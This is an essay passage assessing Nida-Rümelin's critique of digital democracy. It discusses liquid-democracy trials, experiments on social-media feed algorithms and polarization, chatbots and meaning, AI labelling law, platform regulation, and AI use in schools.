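### Liquid democracy in practice

The theorems still apply to delegation, since majority preferences among delegates can also be cyclical. But delegation weakens the objection that responsibility disappears. Delegates who carry other people's votes could be required to vote publicly and explain their decisions, and they could lose those votes the next day, whereas a member of parliament usually keeps their seat for years. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld describe a mass of isolated voters, which fits pure direct democracy much better than a system with delegates.

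Their practical example is Friesland, a rural district in northern Germany that introduced LiquidFeedback in 2012 and gave it up four years later for lack of use. They suggest that people stayed away out of a "deeper insight" that a digital republic would be less rational. This is hard to believe, because they also complain that the theorems are barely known to non-specialists.

Residents of Friesland aged 16 or over could make suggestions and comment on the administration's drafts, but the elected district council kept every decision, so Friesland was not a digital republic. This arrangement is almost exactly the supplement to representative democracy that Nida-Rümelin recommends, so the platform's failure is evidence against his proposal too. People had not lost interest in local politics either. According to Landesamt für Statistik Niedersachsen's *Endgültige Ergebnisse Kreiswahlen*, 47,166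 of 83,568 eligible people voted in the 2016 district election. Turnout was 56.4%, up from 54.6% in 2011.

The study *Policy-Effekte messen* suggests a simpler explanation. It covers 80 citizens' initiatives that succeeded on LiquidFeedback platforms and then went to local councils. Councils were less likely to adopt initiatives as binding decisions when the policy was important. The effects of large projects were often diffuse and hard for citizens to see, which may have discouraged them from taking part. The association Interaktive Demokratie (2025), which promotes such software, still presents Friesland as a model for Europe, but its account focuses on the district's boldness in starting.

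The German Pirate Party left much better data. In *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (2015), Christoph Kling and colleagues analysed the party's use of LiquidFeedback from 2010 to 2013. The platform had 13,836 users, who made 14,964 delegations and cast 499,009 votes on 6,517 initiatives. That is about 77 votes per initiative, in a party that had more than 30,000 members at its peak. A few delegates received enough delegated votes to have great power in theory, but they usually voted with the majority and seldom used that power to overturn a result.

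Nida-Rümelin claims that the Pirates' experiment and the Rousseau platform of Italy's Five Star Movement failed because of "fundamental logical" relationships, but he cites no vote in which a cycle occurred. The Pirates quarrelled over whether members should have to vote under their real names, which was again a conflict between openness and secrecy. Five Star separated from its platform in 2021 after a dispute about money and membership data. In February of that year, 74,537 of roughly 119,500 eligible members had voted on whether to join Mario Draghi's government, and 59% said yes. The 62% turnout suggests that people will vote online if something important depends on the result.

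As Andreas Nitsche explains in The Liquid Democracy Journal, LiquidFeedback's developers built it to strengthen political parties within the parliamentary republic and never wanted to abolish parliaments.

### Populism and competence

Collective irrationality is one of three dangers that Nida-Rümelin sees in radical digital democracy. Another is populism, by which he means turning the public mood straight into decisions. Moods change quickly, so a series of popular decisions can add up to a policy that nobody wants. Citizens might vote for lower taxes in spring and higher pensions in autumn. This is the budget problem again, but the argument here does not depend on Arrow's theorem. He admits that parliaments do not reliably prevent such policies, but thinks that courts, the separation of powers and parliamentary debate make them less likely.

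He calls the remaining danger, loss of competence, the most delicate, because opponents of democracy have always said that ordinary people are unfit to rule. He answers that sensible people know the limits of their own knowledge and take advice. Modern legislation needs lawyers, economists and other specialists, and he fears that instant voting would leave no room for them.

Delegation can make a group's decisions less accurate even if, as supporters of liquid democracy can reply, the people who delegate are those who know their limits. Suppose that two voters are each right 70% of the time, an expert is right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority of the three is right 80.5% of the time, but if both voters delegate to the expert, the figure drops to 75%. *Liquid Democracy. Two Experiments on Delegation in Voting* (2022), by Joseph Campbell, Alessandra Casella and colleagues,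 offers better evidence against liquid democracy than anything in the book. Participants delegated more often than was good for the group, and the groups did worse than those in which everyone voted or in which people could abstain.

### Power and reasons

Regina Kreide, a political theorist broadly sympathetic to Nida-Rümelin, thinks theories of deliberation pay too little attention to power. *Die gefährdete Demokratie* (Kreide 2024) discusses his 2020 book on democracy rather than his case against digital voting. Nida-Rümelin bases democratic legitimacy on a higher-order consensus, an agreement on procedures rather than on particular decisions. Kreide asks who designs these procedures and who gets to take part. She emphasises the power that people create when they act together against injustice, often outside official institutions and sometimes by breaking the law.

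Her question applies well to online voting. Condorcet's example is about the power of whoever sets the agenda. In the Draghi vote, Five Star used the question to advertise a new super-ministry for ecological transition as part of the deal, and the entrepreneur Davide Casaleggio led the association that owned the platform.

Nida-Rümelin, in *Die gefährdete Rationalität der Demokratie* (2024), replied that institutions are not illegitimate just because they come out of power struggles. He accepts criticism of valid laws, but disobedience only in narrow cases. When Kreide asked whether democracy should extend to the economy, he called himself agnostic, though he thinks concentrated private wealth strains democracy. The reply is reasonable about parliaments, which have had centuries to develop checks, but it offers less help with new platforms, where there are no agreed procedures yet.

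Eva Odzuck is an ally of Nida-Rümelin. In *Die Herausforderung der Demokratie im digitalen Zeitalter*, Odzuck (2024) criticizes the Belgian theorist Chantal Mouffe, who holds that politics is a struggle between opponents whom no argument can reconcile. Mouffe accuses deliberative theorists of suppressing conflict for the sake of consensus. Odzuck replies that they mainly want people to justify the use of power to one another, which people can do while they disagree. She adds that Mouffe needs agreement on freedom and equality to keep the struggle peaceful, while denying that anyone can give rational grounds for that agreement.

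Nida-Rümelin needs this defence, since a duty to give reasons protects nobody if people use reasons only to get their way. Odzuck also warns that automated accounts can fake a majority online, which is a practical danger for any platform that measures opinion. But her argument supports public justification wherever it happens, and a well-run referendum campaign may involve more such justification than a parliamentary vote along party lines.

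### Tools for citizens

Nida-Rümelin wants to keep parliaments and make them more open. He wants public offices to publish what they do, exchange views with citizens continuously online, and take their combined comments into account, especially on local matters that residents know well. He also wants to open citizens' assemblies to everyone. These assemblies usually bring together a small group, chosen by lot, to study a question and make recommendations. The German parliament's 2023 assembly on nutrition, for example, had 160 members. If anybody can join, the people with the most time and the strongest opinions will turn up, and the assembly will no longer resemble the population.

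Unequal internet access adds to the imbalance. Nida-Rümelin reports that 98% of highly educated Germans used the internet in 2021, against 76% of those with little education. Among people aged 65 to 74, 21% had never been online.

His main example is abgeordnetenwatch.de, a website where citizens publicly question their representatives. In 2020 it had 2.3 million visitors and received 14,400 questions. Politicians answer about 80% of questions on average. The site keeps a lasting record of what they said, which serves his ideal of public reasons well. He concedes that journalists and campaign groups have become its main users and that it does not influence particular decisions.

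AI could make it easier to include large numbers of people in deliberation. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested an AI mediator in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024). Small groups in Britain answered political questions in writing. A language model drafted several statements for each group, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The program combined the predicted rankings using the Schulze method and showed the members the winning draft. The AI then revised it in response to their criticisms.

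In all, 5,734 people took part. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them clearer and less biased. Group members' views often moved closer together. An online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British population produced similar results.

A margin of 56 to 44 is modest, and the human mediators were not professionals. The participants also never talked to one another. Nida-Rümelin's ideal in *Projekt der Aufklärung* is a conversation in which people listen to each other as equals, whereas here each person read a text that software had distilled from the others' opinions. Still, if the method works for much larger groups, the experiment weakens his claim that a large public cannot exchange reasons.

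The experiment follows his rule that digital tools should support parliaments and not replace them, since the groups made no binding decisions. But the rule alone is too loose. If a ministry receives 50,000 comments and officials read only the AI's summary, the software determines which objections reach them, even though it has no vote. Citizens would need to be able to check the summary against the original comments, and an official would have to answer for anything it left out.

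## Online communication, the public sphere and education

Nida-Rümelin's case for parliaments depends on a public that exchanges reasons, and much of that exchange now takes place on platforms that a few companies own. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld argue that a WhatsApp message is as real an act as a remark made in person, and that it succeeds or fails under the same conditions. They reject the view that online communication is "virtual" and follows its own rules, since gestures, writing and print are media too.

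### Three rules and a parasite

They name three conditions:

- Truthfulness: speakers assert only what they believe.
- Trust: listeners assume that speakers do so.
- Reliability: people check their beliefs against reality, because a sincere person can still be wrong.

The authors explain why communication needs these rules by imagining a Cold War spy who knows that the other side is listening and says whatever will mislead it. The eavesdropper can't take the spy's words at face value and has to guess at the purpose behind them. If everybody talked like this whenever it benefited them, assertions would lose their value and lies would stop working too. The authors find it reassuring that deception is parasitic in this way, working only while most people keep the rules.

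The argument shows that lying cannot become universal, but it can do a lot of damage before that point. The authors don't say how much deception a medium can bear, and the share of honest messages is a poor guide. Spam made up about 47% of email in 2024, according to the security firm Kaspersky, but email still works because filters remove most of it and people recognise many senders. It matters more whether readers can tell honest messages from the rest. The authors reprint a 2017 email in which a supposed heir in Ivory Coast asks for help moving his inheritance. Few people would fall for it, but a forged recording of a daughter's voice is much harder to dismiss.

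Fake news shows why reliability needs a rule separate from truthfulness. One of the most widely shared fake stories of 2016 was a report that Islamic State had called for Hillary Clinton's election. Whoever made it up was untruthful, but a reader who believed it and passed it on was truthful and only failed to check it. The media lawyer Wolfgang Schulz (2026) describes a harder case in *Epistemische Grundlagen der Demokratie*. People who insist, despite the aerial photographs, that Donald Trump's 2017 inauguration drew a record crowd are professing loyalty rather than describing the crowd, so a correction will do little to change their minds.

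The authors' best counterexample is Wikipedia, where contributors who mostly never meet produce knowledge by checking one another's work. They credit a strict ethos, but the procedures deserve at least as much credit, because contributors have to cite published sources and anyone can delete a claim that lacks one. These rules can keep an encyclopaedia reliable even if many contributors lie, whereas a feed that ranks posts by expected clicks promotes them whether or not anyone has checked them.

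### From lost editors to closed groups

In the Körber study, Nida-Rümelin explains how such feeds could damage democracy. Newspapers and broadcasters lose influence, and with them the editors who used to separate well-founded reports from obvious nonsense. Algorithms select the news instead, aiming to keep users on the platform so that it can sell more advertising. Since people pay more attention to information that confirms their opinions, their feeds show them more of it and less of anything else. The American activist Eli Pariser called the result a filter bubble. Most users mistake their feed for a neutral selection of news. They increasingly talk to people who agree with them, until different groups can no longer argue with one another. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld see this in the American election campaign of 2016 and the Turkish dispute over constitutional reform in 2017.

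The most direct test was an experiment with more than 23,000 Facebook users, reported in *Like-Minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing* (2023). Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third for three months around the 2020 US election. This did not make users' opinions less extreme or their feelings about the other party warmer. Yet the review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) reports experiments in which people became more extreme and more hostile after interacting in like-minded groups, and less hostile after meeting in mixed ones. Closed groups can have the effect Nida-Rümelin fears, but showing people fewer like-minded posts for a few months did not undo it.

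On X, the algorithm did change opinions. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, and 4.7 points more likely to prioritize Republican issues such as immigration and crime. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Users had begun to follow conservative activists while it was on, and kept following them afterwards. Neither switch changed party loyalty or hostility between the parties.

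The algorithm demoted posts from traditional media, which supports the claim about editors. The results fit a filter bubble less well, because a bubble should harden opinion on both sides. This algorithm moved average opinion in one direction, although views on the investigations seem to have shifted mainly among loyal Trump supporters. It worked more like a newspaper with a political line, so users would have reason to worry about who controls the selection even if they saw plenty of opposing opinions.

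Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a browser extension to rerank the X feeds of 1,256 Americans for ten days, moving hostile and antidemocratic posts up or down. Seeing fewer such posts made people feel about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them feel colder. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, American attitudes usually take three years to change that much.

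A larger and longer trial, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), found a smaller effect. It tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 election. On average, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees. The overall index of polarisation fell by only 0.03 standard deviations, and news knowledge and support for political violence did not change. Two of the rankings reduced polarisation when assessed individually. One of them inserted news from 95 credible and politically diverse sources, which is close to what Nida-Rümelin wants.

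All these experiments changed some people's feeds while their friends' feeds stayed the same, so they may not show what happens when a whole platform changes. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates that a chronological feed would consistently make the debate as a whole less segregated, even if individuals remained just as hostile. That would be enough for Nida-Rümelin, whose theory requires opposing groups to keep talking but not to like each other. The experiments on individual users were also American, and results may differ in a country with several parties and strong public broadcasters.

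### Why chatbots only appear to communicate

The British philosopher Paul Grice explained meaning through intentions. Speakers mean something by an utterance if they intend

1. to bring about a belief or an action in the listener,
2. that the listener recognises this intention, and
3. that recognising it gives the listener a reason to respond.

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld illustrate this with someone who warns distant people of a forest fire by sending up smoke in bursts. The observers need no code if they see that the bursts are deliberate and work out why. They could also infer the fire from its own smoke, but nobody would have meant anything by that smoke. Since chatbots have no mental states, the authors conclude that they mean nothing by their sentences and only appear to communicate.

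Another of their examples, a sign that prohibits bathing, complicates this. The sign works because an authority put it up, even if no official is there. A company can give a chatbot authority in the same way. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. Grice's account does not easily cover this case, in which an organisation is responsible for a statement that nobody there intended.

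The authors also thought that people can usually recognize chatbots quickly. In 2017 Weidenfeld told the program Cleverbot that it only simulated emotions, and the program replied that it owned a Tiguan called Akira. On another site, "Millie" answered a question about boredom by asking about last night's television. Weidenfeld identified both as machines because they changed the subject abruptly.

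This method no longer works. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a human and a program at the same time and then say which was the human. They picked GPT-4.5, which had been instructed to play a persona, 73% of the time, far more often than they picked the real person. This result removes the evidence that made Nida-Rümelin's view look obvious, but it does not refute the view, since he had already denied that a chatbot's success in a 2014 Turing test showed any likeness to a human being.

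Chatbots can also change minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 models. The models were most persuasive when they filled their answers with factual claims, but techniques that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Chatbots can weaken false beliefs too. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that talking to a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they believed reduced people's belief in it by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months.

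A text can contain good reasons even if nobody meant it, and readers can check an argument without knowing its author. The authors hold that a chatbot cannot be truthful, because it has no beliefs to express. It can still be more or less reliable, and their theory would be more useful if it distinguished reliability from truthfulness.

The case for labelling is stronger now that people can't spot a chatbot. Since 2020, German law has required labels on automated posts from accounts that look like a person's. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply in August 2026, requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and also covers deepfakes. Schulz points out that an advantage of such rules is that authorities can check where a message came from without judging whether it is true.

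But labels do not make people harder to persuade. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues, in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), showed AI-written policy arguments to 1,601 Americans. Most of those who saw a label believed it, but the arguments persuaded them as much as people who saw no label. Labels can show people whether a person is speaking to them, but they offer little protection against a convincing falsehood. People determined to deceive will also leave them off.

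### Broadcasting rules for the feed

Nida-Rümelin wants to treat news feeds, but not private messages, as a new form of broadcasting. He reasons that feeds address the public even when they are personalised, and that the algorithm selects content as an editorial team would. In 1986 Germany's Constitutional Court required a minimum of balance, objectivity and mutual respect from broadcasters. He would extend this requirement to feeds by amending the states' broadcasting treaty, but a new media treaty had already replaced it in 2020. The new treaty forbids influential platforms to discriminate against journalistic content and makes them disclose how they select and rank it, but it does not require a balanced feed.

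EU law does not require one either. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must assess and reduce the risks they pose to public debate and elections. They must also offer a feed not based on profiling, which meets one of his demands almost exactly. The X experiment gives reason to doubt that this option will have much effect. About three-quarters of participants were using the algorithmic feed, which is the default, and those who left it did not change their views. A rule about the default would probably have more effect than a right to opt out.

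He also suggests that platforms could confront users with opposing positions, but this can backfire. In *Exposure to Opposing Views on Social Media Can Increase Political Polarization* (2018), Christopher Bail and colleagues paid Republicans to follow an account that shared liberal messages, and the Republicans became more conservative. Adding good journalism from varied sources, as Stray and colleagues did, looks like the safer way to pursue balance.

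The obvious objection is free speech. Broadcasters accept duties with a licence, but most people who post on a platform are private citizens with every right to be one-sided and rude. An authority that enforced objectivity and respect would have power over lawful opinions. In *Projekt der Aufklärung*, Nida-Rümelin opposes the suppression of unwelcome opinions because it obstructs the search for truth and disregards the interests of those who hold them. He also doubts that private companies should decide who may speak, as Twitter did when it suspended Trump. But he does not explain what a regulator should do about an insulting but lawful post. He thinks short posts on X leave no room for careful argument, so a great many would violate a strict standard.

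His comparison with editors suggests a better answer than the one he gives. If the algorithm is the editor, the duty of balance should apply to how it ranks posts, not to individual posts. Schulz similarly proposes regulating amplification and the ease of sharing, so that the state does not supervise what is true. He also notes that this is legally difficult because German broadcasting law imposes duties on organisations with a public mandate, whereas platforms have no such mandate and operate worldwide. He considers the Digital Services Act and the European Media Freedom Act first steps. The Media Freedom Act gives news organisations some protection against arbitrary removal of their content by large platforms.

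A public European network would avoid part of this problem because it could set its own standards. Nida-Rümelin suggests that a public foundation own it, to limit government influence. He wants the network to provide infrastructure for others rather than another channel for existing broadcasters. No EU law creates such a network, and people would have little reason to join before their friends did. The EU's data protection supervisor ran a pilot social network for EU institutions from 2022 to 2024, and closed it after failing to find another institution to take it over. Although the pilot was small, it suggests that money and a permanent owner matter more than software.

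The law has advanced furthest on researchers' access to data. Since October 2025, approved researchers can demand internal data from the largest platforms to study risks to society. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Nida-Rümelin wants broader access, including to data for medicine and town planning. Even full access would not replace the experiments on feeds, because it would not let researchers change what users see. They use browser extensions to do that, but these do not work in phone apps, where much of the scrolling happens.

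### Access, knowledge and judgment

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld argue that human rights protect everyone from serious damage to their self-respect, but what counts as exclusion changes with society. State schooling became a human right only when modern conditions made it possible. Likewise, nobody had a right to the internet while only a few people used it. As more people communicate online, those without access lose essential information and a way to be heard, and at some point the state has a duty to connect them.

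The International Telecommunication Union estimates that about 6 billion people were online in 2025 and 2.2 billion were not, so the argument's condition now holds in most countries. Germany already gives households a legal right to a basic connection at an affordable price. Awkwardly, the argument implies that the last few people offline in a rich country have the strongest claim and a village where nobody is connected has the weakest, unless one compares the village with the rest of the world. It also gives people who stay offline by choice a reason to demand that public offices keep their counters and paper forms.

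Access alone does not make people knowledgeable. The authors define knowledge as justified true belief, so data becomes knowledge only when someone has assessed and interpreted it. In the film *The Lawnmower Man* (1992), a scientist loads disks into a gardener's brain, and the gardener becomes a tyrant who can't tell the virtual world from the real one. Librarians, publishers and editors used to do much of the sorting before texts reached readers. Now readers have to do more of it themselves, which requires power of judgment, the ability to weigh reasons and evidence and form one's own view.

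Nida-Rümelin argues that schools should keep teaching a canon, a shared body of basic knowledge, even though anyone can now look up facts. People need to know something about a subject to ask a useful question or notice an absurd answer, and they need some undisputed facts in common even to disagree. He takes seriously the complaints that dead white men dominate the traditional canon and that it can hold back pupils from poorer families. He replies that any selection is somewhat arbitrary but that having no canon would be worse. The case for shared knowledge is convincing, but it leaves open who should choose what the canon includes.

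They are less convincing when they argue that the use of digital products doesn't belong in the core of schooling because the products change so fast. Some digital skills last. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew, in *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), watched historians, Stanford students and professional fact-checkers judge unfamiliar websites. The historians and students often stayed on the page and trusted it because it looked professional. The fact-checkers quickly opened other tabs to find out who was behind the site, and they reached better conclusions in less time. The historians had not learned this habit in years of studying history, but schools can teach it.

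Nida-Rümelin's view of AI in schools follows from his idea of education as the formation of a person. In the Körber study, he welcomes software that gives pupils feedback and tracks their progress, but calls replacing teachers with robots a decline of humanity. His later description of AI systems as plagiarism machines suggests that he would not want pupils to let AI write their essays.

*Vox Populi, Vox ChatGPT* (Zuber and Gogoll 2023) applies Nida-Rümelin's ideas to language models more fully than he has. Zuber and Gogoll, who worked at the institute he helped direct, take from Kant the point that no set of rules can replace judgment. To apply a rule, a person must see that it fits the case, and if that took another rule, applying that one would require judgment too. The rule against plagiarism, for example, doesn't settle whether it covers a paragraph that a chatbot drafted. Judgment therefore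 takes practice, which pupils miss when they let a model formulate their arguments. Zuber and Gogoll want schools to teach children to put their own thoughts into words and to use AI as a support.

An experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school pupils supports this for mathematics. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found that pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than pupils without one, but 17% worse in the exam, which they took without it. Another group used a version that gave teacher-designed hints and withheld the answers. These pupils did even better in practice, and about as well in the exam as those who had practised without AI.
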